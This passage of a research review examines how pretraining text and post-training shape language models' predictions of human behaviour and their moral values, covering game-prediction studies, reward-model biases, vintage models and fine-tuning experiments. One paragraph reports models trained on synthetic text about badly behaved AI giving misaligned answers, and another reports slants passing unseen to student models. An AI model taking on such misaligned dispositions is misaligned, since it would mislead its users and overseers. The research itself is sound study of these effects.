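- The matrix games are ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the first, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray. In the second, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

The researchers gave each model the rules and the transcript up to a decision, then looked at the probabilities it assigned to the possible decisions as the next word. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, its predicted chance of acceptance would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The researchers then correlated the predictions with the players' actual decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, and judged the model with the higher correlation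 to be the better predictor.

They left out a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the possible decisions, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. This removed about half of the 480 comparisons.

| Game | Human decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
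| Matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons (91%). Without either filter, they won 380 of 480 (79%). The comparisons are not independent, because every model was tested on the same decisions and the Qwen family of models supplied 97 of the 235. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

Prompt format doesn't explain the result. Post-trained models normally receive text marked up as a chat, and base models receive plain text. When both got plain text, base models won five times as often as post-trained ones, and the ratio was about the same when both got the chat format.

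A post-trained model might also have been choosing its own move instead of predicting a person's. To check this, Shapira and colleagues reworded the bargaining and negotiation prompts to ask what a participant had decided. Base models still did better in 105 of 108 comparisons. Asking for a prediction didn't close the gap in these games, although it had brought all four general models closer to the real answers on the survey questions that Wedgwood and colleagues used.

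### Where post-trained models did better

Post-trained models had the advantage in the first round, when the players had no history with each other.

| Game | Round 1: base won | Round 1: post-trained won | Later rounds: base won | Later rounds: post-trained won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 | 61 | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 | 39 | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 | 30 | 31 | 8 |

Only the first-round lead in bargaining is clearly larger than chance would produce, but post-trained models also led on two other datasets. One contains about 93,000 decisions from 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71 pairs. The other contains 1,001 choices between two lotteries, with no opponent. For example, one lottery pays $10 with a 60% chance and otherwise $2, while the other pays $7 with an 80% chance and otherwise $1. Post-trained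 models predicted these choices better in 62 of 90 pairs.

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pulls a model's predictions towards "normative" behaviour, which helps when people behave that way and hurts when they don't. If it had simply damaged the model's knowledge of people, post-trained models should have done worse everywhere. In the single-round games, people's choices correlated fairly well (r = 0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. Post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with the equilibrium than base models' did, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.28.

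However, "normative" can refer to what is rational in game theory or to what people morally approve of. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the rational choice in game theory is betrayal, because it serves the player's own interests. The people who rate a model's answers probably prefer cooperation and fairness. A shift towards the equilibrium is therefore good evidence that post-trained models favour textbook answers, but weaker evidence that they favour what people morally approve of.

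Shapira and colleagues cite a related paper, *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are* (Ryan Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which found that models predict rational behaviour too often. But they also cite Itzhak and colleagues, who found that training models to follow instructions gave them cognitive biases that the base models lacked, so post-training doesn't move models towards rationality in every respect.

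### How rewards could hide what a model has learned

Shapira and colleagues explain the shift with a known result about training on rewards. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and under that penalty the ideal end point of training is:

p_post(x) ∝ p_base(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here p_base(x) is the base model's probability for a response x, r(x) is the reward for that response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives a player who has just been cheated a 40% chance of retaliating and a 60% chance of forgiving. If forgiving earns one more unit of reward than retaliating and β is 0.5, the odds of forgiving rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the chance of retaliation falls to about 8%. Even if the base model's estimate was accurate, a user of the finished assistant would no longer see it.

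In the bargaining results for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the correlation between the model's predicted probabilities of acceptance and people's decisions was 0.35 before post-training and −0.36 afterwards. The post-trained model therefore tended to rate acceptance as more likely when people refused. A general preference for agreeable moves is not enough to explain this reversal. If the reward favoured acceptance by the same margin every time, every probability of acceptance would rise, but the offers would stay in the same order from least to most likely to succeed, so the correlation should stay positive. Post-training apparently changed how the model responded to the details of an offer.

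### What base models may have learned from text

These results suggest that the written record alone does not explain models' unrealistic predictions about people. Players in repeated games bluff, retaliate and stop trusting sellers who have misled them. Base models predicted some of this behaviour, so text seems to contain usable information about retaliation and reciprocity. If an assistant predicts that people will be more reasonable than they are, its developer may have introduced that error after pretraining.

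Part of the base models' success may come simply from continuing patterns, which they are good at. By the fifth round, the transcript shows what the player did in the first four, so a base model could predict another betrayal after a run of betrayals without having learned anything about why people retaliate. This would also fit the finding that the base models' advantage begins in the second round.

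Copying a player's earlier responses to offers can't explain the bargaining results. An acceptance ends that game, so those responses were all refusals, and a model that just copied them would predict a refusal every time. Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

The games also differ from ordinary life. All the players faced language models, although most didn't know it, and people may react differently to a machine's odd replies than to another person's. Someone who bluffs over money may be honest with his sister. The models had published weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so the leading commercial assistants could behave differently, although the base models' advantage in bargaining grew with size.

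Correlation is a poor measure of whether a model predicts the right rate of bad behavior. If players betray each other 50% of the time in one situation and 60% in another, a model that predicted 10% and 20% would be 40 percentage points too low both times, but this error would not lower its correlation.

The correlations were also modest. Only four of the 480 comparisons included a model that reached 0.5. But correlation can make good predictions look weak when the outcomes are individual decisions. Suppose people accept 80% of offers in half of the situations and 20% in the other half. A model that predicted these rates exactly would still have a correlation of only 0.6, because the rates don't indicate which individuals will go against the majority.

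### Samples that drift towards the ideal

A model can know what is usual and still not use that knowledge. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2024), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues showed this with an invented hobby called "glubbing", which a model couldn't have read about. They gave GPT-4 a list of the hours 100 people spent glubbing, about 45 on average, with a grade beside each number. In one version more hours earned a better grade, in another fewer hours did, and in a third the best grades went to people near the average.

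The researchers asked GPT-4 to pick a sample number of hours and, separately, to state the average, and repeated each request 100 times. It put the average at about 45 in every version of the prompt. Its samples averaged 46.7 when more hours were better, 36.5 when fewer were better, and 45.0 when the average was best. GPT-4 could summarise the list correctly, but its samples moved towards whatever the prompt presented as good.

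One objection is that "pick a sample number" is ambiguous. The version that favoured fewer hours also said that doctors warned of serious health risks, so a low number could be sensible advice. But when Sivaprasad and colleagues asked for a number representative of the distribution, the samples still averaged 40.3. When they asked for an illustrative number, the average was 43.4, and it fell to 40.4 when they added a warning not to go lower than was likely.

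*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) then extended the comparison to 500 real quantities, from hours of television to tax evasion. Its project page reports that samples from 15 models leaned strongly towards the ideal, and that this tendency increased with model size and with post-training. This is consistent with the results from repeated games, but it doesn't show that post-training created the tendency. The experiments copied a design from research on humans, whose first thoughts also mix the usual with the ideal. Models may therefore have learned some of this tendency from what people wrote.

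The results for moral acts in particular are less convincing than they look. In one run, GPT-4 gave the following figures.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies a person tells in a week | 11.2 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of high-school students who cheat on an exam | 64% | 0% | 3% |
| Times a person swears in a day | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| Hours a person sleeps in a night | 7.5 | 8 | 3 |
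| Calories a person consumes in a day | 2,500 | 2,000 | 4 |

Every sample in that run was between 2 and 4, whatever the quantity, so GPT-4 may just have produced small numbers. Since the ideal number of lies is zero, any small number looks like a shift towards the ideal. The invented hobby is better evidence, because its samples stayed near 45 when the prompt favoured neither more nor fewer hours. The averages in the table are also GPT-4's own estimates, so they don't show whether it is right about how often people lie.

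### Predictions about people trying to quit smoking

Some of the gap between predicted and real behaviour isn't unique to language models. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) used data from four studies of health apps, three for people trying to quit smoking and one for mental well-being. In one task, a model had to imagine a smoker who thought preparing to quit was unimportant, felt confident of managing it and didn't much want feedback from a human. It then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much effort this person would put into a preparatory activity after receiving such feedback. Human raters made the same kind of prediction from the same information.

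The models did about as well as the human raters, and well enough to be of some use in designing an app when no real data exist. But both fell short of what data from real users could provide. The raters' lifetime of experience outside text gave them no clear advantage over the models, so a more complete written record might not have closed the gap with real user data either.

The gap may not be a drift towards approval, because three facts about a smoker leave a great deal undetermined. Users also rated their own effort and may have overrated it. All five models had been post-trained, so the results can't show whether base models would have predicted better. The results also varied by a relatively large amount between paraphrases of the same prompt.

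### No test with known rates

None of these studies tests models on everyday moral acts whose true frequency is known. It is also hard to guess which findings would carry over to such acts. People who meet in a bank queue will probably never see each other again, so their encounter is more like a single-round game, where post-trained models predicted better. Siblings or flatmates remember past favours and slights, so their behaviour may be more like a repeated game.

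A suitable test would ask a base model and its post-trained version what share of people do something, then compare both answers with an actual count, such as one from ticket inspections or an experiment with lost wallets. Reporting bias would make people seem worse than they are, while a pull towards the ideal would make them seem better. These errors could cancel out in any one case, so the test should cover several places and situations. The researchers would also have to use unpublished results, since a model could otherwise repeat a figure from its training data.

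## Training experiments

Experiments can help separate the influence of a model's training text from that of the company that trained it. A researcher changes the text or one stage of training, keeps the rest the same, and measures the effect on the model's values. Most of these experiments use small open models. Most also change post-training rather than pretraining, since pretraining from scratch costs far more.

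### What reward models inherit

A reward model is a language model that developers retrain to score answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then train an assistant to produce answers that score well. The reward model's scores are supposed to reflect the judgement of the people who made the comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores also reflect the original language model.

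Researchers tested ten leading reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as a possible answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers then compared the ranks of words about agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), with those of words about communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends").

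Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten top answers included five communion words and no agency words. A Llama-based model's top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, a much smaller gap. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same comparisons. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

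The results for moral foundations are less clear. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and purity higher. If these differences reflected values, they should reverse when the prompt asks for the worst thing, but only the difference on care clearly did. For authority, loyalty and purity, the same model family ranked the words higher under both prompts, so those differences may show only how likely a model is to give such words as answers to any prompt.

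Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for the first third of training and then stopped closing. In their tests, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, reward models based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both. Another pair, which other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, also remained far apart, although the training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

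Since the data and settings were identical, the difference must come from the starting models. Google and Meta had already post-trained those models, but the base versions showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to the same words, so at least part of the difference predates post-training. Its cause is much harder to identify, because the companies don't publish their corpora and their models differ in design as well as in text. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining affects values, but it doesn't show that authorship skew or reporting bias produced the effect. A one-word answer about the greatest thing ever is also very different from a judgement about somebody's behaviour.

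### Moral distinctions in base models

Researchers can also look for moral content in the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven base models and the post-trained version of each.

The researchers started with about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations, plus a control set about breaches of social convention. For each foundation, they averaged the model's activations at the end of that foundation's scenarios and subtracted the average for the other scenarios. This gave a direction in activation space that separates the foundation's scenarios from the rest. They then gave the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and checked whether posts labelled "care" lay further along the care direction than posts without that label.

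In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation passed this test, but the threshold was low. Random guessing would place a post with the label further along the direction than a post without it 50% of the time, and the researchers report only that every combination exceeded 55%. They also took each model's figures from the layer that separated the posts best, which makes the results look somewhat stronger.

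Post-training sharpened the distinction for care in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and for purity in Mistral, but blurred the distinctions for all five moral foundations in the smallest Qwen. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rearranges moral distinctions that models already have. They also found that pushing a model's internal numbers along the direction for one foundation shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 cases.

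This counts against the idea that base models have no moral structure until annotators supply it. But a model can distinguish purity from loyalty without giving weight to either, as an atheist who has read many sermons can. The researchers did not change the pretraining text, so their results also can't show how a different mix of writers would have affected these distinctions.

### Changing what the corpus says about AI

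The most direct test is to pretrain the same kind of model several times on corpora that differ in one respect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), but they varied how the text described AI systems rather than people. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models, adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI to some corpora and documents about well-behaved AI to others.

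Models trained on more text about badly behaved AI gave misaligned answers more often. Training on extra documents about good behaviour cut the rate of such answers from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

The amount of text about good and bad conduct in a corpus can therefore change how a model acts. This is the closest experimental support for the worry about reporting bias, but generalizing from text about AI to text about people is a large step. An assistant learns that it is an AI system, so it may treat stories about AI as descriptions of itself. Stories about people who push into queues might change how it describes people without changing what it recommends. The added documents were also synthetic and made much the same point, whereas reports of bad behaviour in ordinary text come from millions of unrelated writers.

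### Models trained on old books

Some researchers have trained models only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call these "vintage" language models, a phrase they credit to Owain Evans. Training one might seem a good way to find out how much a model's values depend on when its text was written and by whom.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on English text published between 1700 and 1913. Their corpus shows how narrow the surviving record can be. Digitised books from Harvard Library's collections supplied 97.68% of it. Proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, supplied only 0.07%, so the corpus contains very little of the witness testimony that historians use to study ordinary conduct. Most of the text is from the nineteenth century, so the model's moral judgements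 would not necessarily be typical of 1913.

Luo and colleagues tested the model's language skills and its knowledge of history, but not its values. They took unusual care to keep modern language out of post-training, using only answers built from words in the old documents. Some later text still got into the corpus, because library records often date a journal by its first issue. They traced a response about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a volume misdated this way. They also warn that later social values could have leaked in unnoticed, which is harder to check than a date.

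Levine and his co-authors built Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it on English text published before 1931. The corpus includes newspapers, periodicals, patents and case law as well as books, so the people who wrote it were probably more varied than those whose books are in Harvard's library. Talkie is the only one of these models that has been used in an experiment about morality. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment, which measured changes in people rather than in the model.

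In one experiment, 240 people in the United States and Britain guessed the moral verdicts of either Talkie or OpenAI's gpt-5.5. One item, adapted from a 1936 opinion poll, was about a married woman who takes a job when her husband can already support her. Before and after guessing, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the gpt-5.5 group.

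Yakura and colleagues present this as a way to reduce the illusion of moral decline, but participants may just have replaced one mistake with another. They also became less convinced that people in the past had lived up to their values better than people do now. They drew that conclusion about conduct solely from a model's opinions, which are closer to a record of published approval and disapproval.

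The experiment also can't show that the age of the text produced the difference, because the two models also differ in size, ability and style. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from Talkie only in its cutoff date. Levine and colleagues released a twin of Talkie trained on modern web text, which would make a much fairer comparison, but none of these studies put the same moral questions to both Talkie and its twin.

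Even a difference between the twins could have several causes. Web text is more recent, but its authors also include many people who could never have published a book in 1900, and web pages and books suit different subjects. Luo and colleagues point out that Talkie's developers used feedback from a modern AI model to post-train the conversational version, so some of its manners may date from the 2020s. A fair test would therefore use the base models.

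### Copying demonstrations

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, before training it on comparisons. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how a model's values changed over both stages.

Researchers put 550 questions on 11 contested subjects to each of four base models at intervals during training. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. One question was whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified the replies as supportive, opposed or neutral, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 92% of a sample of 100.

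The same base model acquired different values depending on its training examples. One set, WildChat, consists of real conversations with an OpenAI assistant, and 72.3% of its relevant answers were neutral. The other, Alpaca, is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant answers supported whatever the question was about. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca hardly became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

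These examples were mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions. Models also acquired values from them as a side effect, and with WildChat those values came largely from OpenAI's earlier assistant. A slant in a finished model may therefore come more from another company's caution than from books or web pages.

Training on two popular sets of comparisons then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which is a little too strong, because one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They found that the better and worse answers in these sets mostly took the same position and differed in style, which is a convincing explanation for the small changes. When they built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raised support for immigration by 0.53 in the small Llama. Another method, proximal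 policy optimization, had almost no effect at its normal settings, because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

### Varying one group's share of the opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied what happens when one group supplies more of the answers than another. This is a small-scale version of authorship skew in which each group's share is known.

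Their data came from OpinionQA, the set of American survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. They compared two groups at a time, divided by party, education or religion, and kept only the questions on which the groups' most common answers differed. They wrote 25 rewordings of half of the questions for training. They made 11 versions of the training data, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and the other group's answers made up the rest.

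They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on both halves of the questions. The covered questions had appeared in training in other words, and the uncovered ones had not appeared at all. If a model matches group A's usual answer on n_A questions and group B's on n_B, its agreement score is:

Agreement = n_A / (n_A + n_B)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides with the groups equally often. The amplification score compares this with p, the share of the training data that gave group A's answers:

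Amplification = Agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

Amplification = p − Agreement, if p is below 0.5

In an invented example, group A supplies 70% of the answers in the training data. On 100 covered questions, the model matches group A 88 times, group B ten times and neither group twice. Its agreement score is 88 / 98, or 0.90, and subtracting group A's share of 0.70 gives an amplification score of 0.20. On 100 uncovered questions, it matches group A 52 times, group B 33 times and neither 15 times. Agreement is then 52 / 85, or 0.61, and amplification is −0.09. The model still matches group A more often than group B on the uncovered questions, but group A's share of those matches is smaller than its share of the training data.

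The real results followed the same pattern. The table gives average amplification in percentage points, with the range across the three models.

| Groups divided by | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Party | +11.5 to +12.1 | −5.4 to +0.8 |
| Education | +5.5 to +14.2 | −17.7 to −11.9 |
| Religion | +11.6 to +14.1 | −4.8 to −4.2 |

Some amplification is expected when a model must choose one answer. If 70% of the examples for a question give group A's answer, a model that has learned this proportion perfectly will pick group A's answer every time. Liu and colleagues checked whether this explained the amplification by using the model's full set of probabilities instead of its top choice, and the amplification remained. The amplification mostly disappeared when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, but the model's agreement with a group still rose with that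 group's share of the data.

For authorship skew, this means a moderate majority can have disproportionate influence. But the experiment used short survey answers with no information about who gave them. In a pretraining corpus, an opinion usually comes with clues about its author, so a model could learn that different groups hold different views instead of adopting the more common one. The amplification figures are therefore better evidence about how to assemble post-training data than about the effect of the written record.

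A second round of imitation on balanced data removed an existing preference, returning the model to about 0.5 wherever it had started. DPO on balanced data changed the preference little, and removing a strong one with DPO required data in which the opposing group had a clear majority.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how a slant could spread from one model to another through text that doesn't mention it. They trained pairs of Llama models to favour opposite groups, had each answer 5,000 ordinary questions, such as school maths problems, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models took on their teachers' leanings in every combination tested, even though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions and a developer checking it for slanted opinions would have found nothing to remove.

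### Asking people to state the rule

If unprompted writing leaves out ordinary norms, developers can ask people to state them. Jiang and colleagues used this approach to train Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts. Its bank of 1.7 million judgements includes many that people wrote only because researchers paid them.

For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), one of the sources for that bank, annotators read a short description of a situation and wrote down the rule of thumb behind it. One of their rules is that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Few people would write that down without being asked unless someone had just broken the rule.

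The added judgements seemed to make a big difference. In the 2021 paper on Delphi, human judges accepted about 92% of its answers, compared with about 52% for GPT-3. That version of GPT-3 was a base model that had not been trained to give verdicts and was given no examples in the prompt, so some of the gap must come from the format of the answers. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), makes more modest claims, describing Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of American participants and has limited cultural awareness.

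Surveys also elicit statements that people would not have volunteered. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (2025), Suh and colleagues trained models on about 70,000 sets of survey results, each showing how one group had answered one question. This reduced the distance between the models' predictions and people's answers by up to 46%, and the models also improved on surveys they had not seen. Suh and colleagues used survey answers to improve portrayed values, rather than to shift default values as the Liu experiments did.

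Asking people for statements directly reduces reporting bias. Caption writers given new instructions included facts about photographs that people normally omit, and asking people for the rule behind a situation seems to bring out manners they would otherwise leave unstated. Some conduct goes unstated only because nobody has asked about it, and this method can put it into words.

Elicitation can't capture what annotators can't describe, such as how a nurse knows when to stop talking. Someone also has to choose the situations. Many of those used to train Delphi came from Reddit and advice columns, where people write about conflicts, so a custom that never causes trouble is unlikely to appear. Survey designers also concentrate on disputed questions. Liu and his co-authors went further and removed every question whose most common answer was the same in both of their groups. This suited their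 purpose but excluded the norms that the groups share.

Most elicited statements also record whether people approve of an act, not how often they do it. A rule about running a blender at dawn doesn't show how many people run one then. To teach a model how common a behaviour is, a developer would have to add counts or recordings of behaviour. Rossi and colleagues' recordings of small favours in kitchens would be more useful for this than another million verdicts.

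### Whether pretraining or post-training decides

Christian's team found that the influence of pretraining persists, while Bhatia's found that imitation early in post-training largely sets a model's values. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each team varied a different stage of training and found that it mattered. Christian's team changed the starting model and kept the post-training data the same. Bhatia's team changed the post-training data and found that the same starting models diverged. Neither team measured the two influences on a common scale, and Bhatia's explicitly leaves the contribution of pretraining to later work.

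The experiments also measured different things: a reward model's slight preference for the word "Freedom" over "Love", and the position a model takes in replies about immigration, a subject companies expect their assistants to be asked about. A model could copy a neutral answer on immigration from its training examples and still keep its preference between the two words.

Both studies found that training on ordinary comparisons between answers does little to change the values a model already has, whether those come from the base model or from the examples it first learned to copy. The finding that DPO on balanced data leaves an old preference in place is consistent with this.

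The Liu experiments can't show how much pretraining contributes, because the base models didn't give meaningful answers to the survey questions. Before any training on the task, they chose the first option listed at least 94.9% of the time. This is also a reason for some caution about older surveys of base models, where a tendency like this could be mistaken for an opinion.

Most likely, demonstrations largely determine a model's default answers on the subjects they cover, and pretraining matters more elsewhere. The Liu experiments support this, since preferences spread only partly to uncovered questions. Everyday conduct is mostly uncovered, because few developers write example answers about matters such as how long to hold a stranger's gaze. Post-training can also hide useful things a model learned from text, as it seems to have done in the repeated games. But all of this evidence comes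 from open models with at most about 70 billion parameters, and the leading companies use much more post-training data than these researchers did.

None of these experiments varies reporting bias about moral acts while holding everything else fixed. Christian and colleagues compared models whose corpora differ in unknown ways, and the vintage models differ from modern ones in almost everything. Tice and colleagues changed text about machines. The Liu experiments varied who supplied the opinions, so they test authorship skew, not the tendency to write about breaches.

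Researchers could afford to run a small version of the missing experiment. They could invent a town with its own queuing custom, as Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby, so that no model would already know how often people there broke the rule. They would write two sets of documents with the same authors, length and style. In one set, reports of people following and breaking the custom would match the town's true rates, and in the other, nearly all the reports would describe breaches. After training a copy of the same base model on each set, they would ask both copies how often people break the custom and whether breaking it is wrong. Reporting bias should distort the answer about frequency, but it might leave the moral judgement unchanged or even make it clearer, since complaints reveal norms. The researchers could then give both copies the same post-training to test whether any difference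 survives in an assistant.
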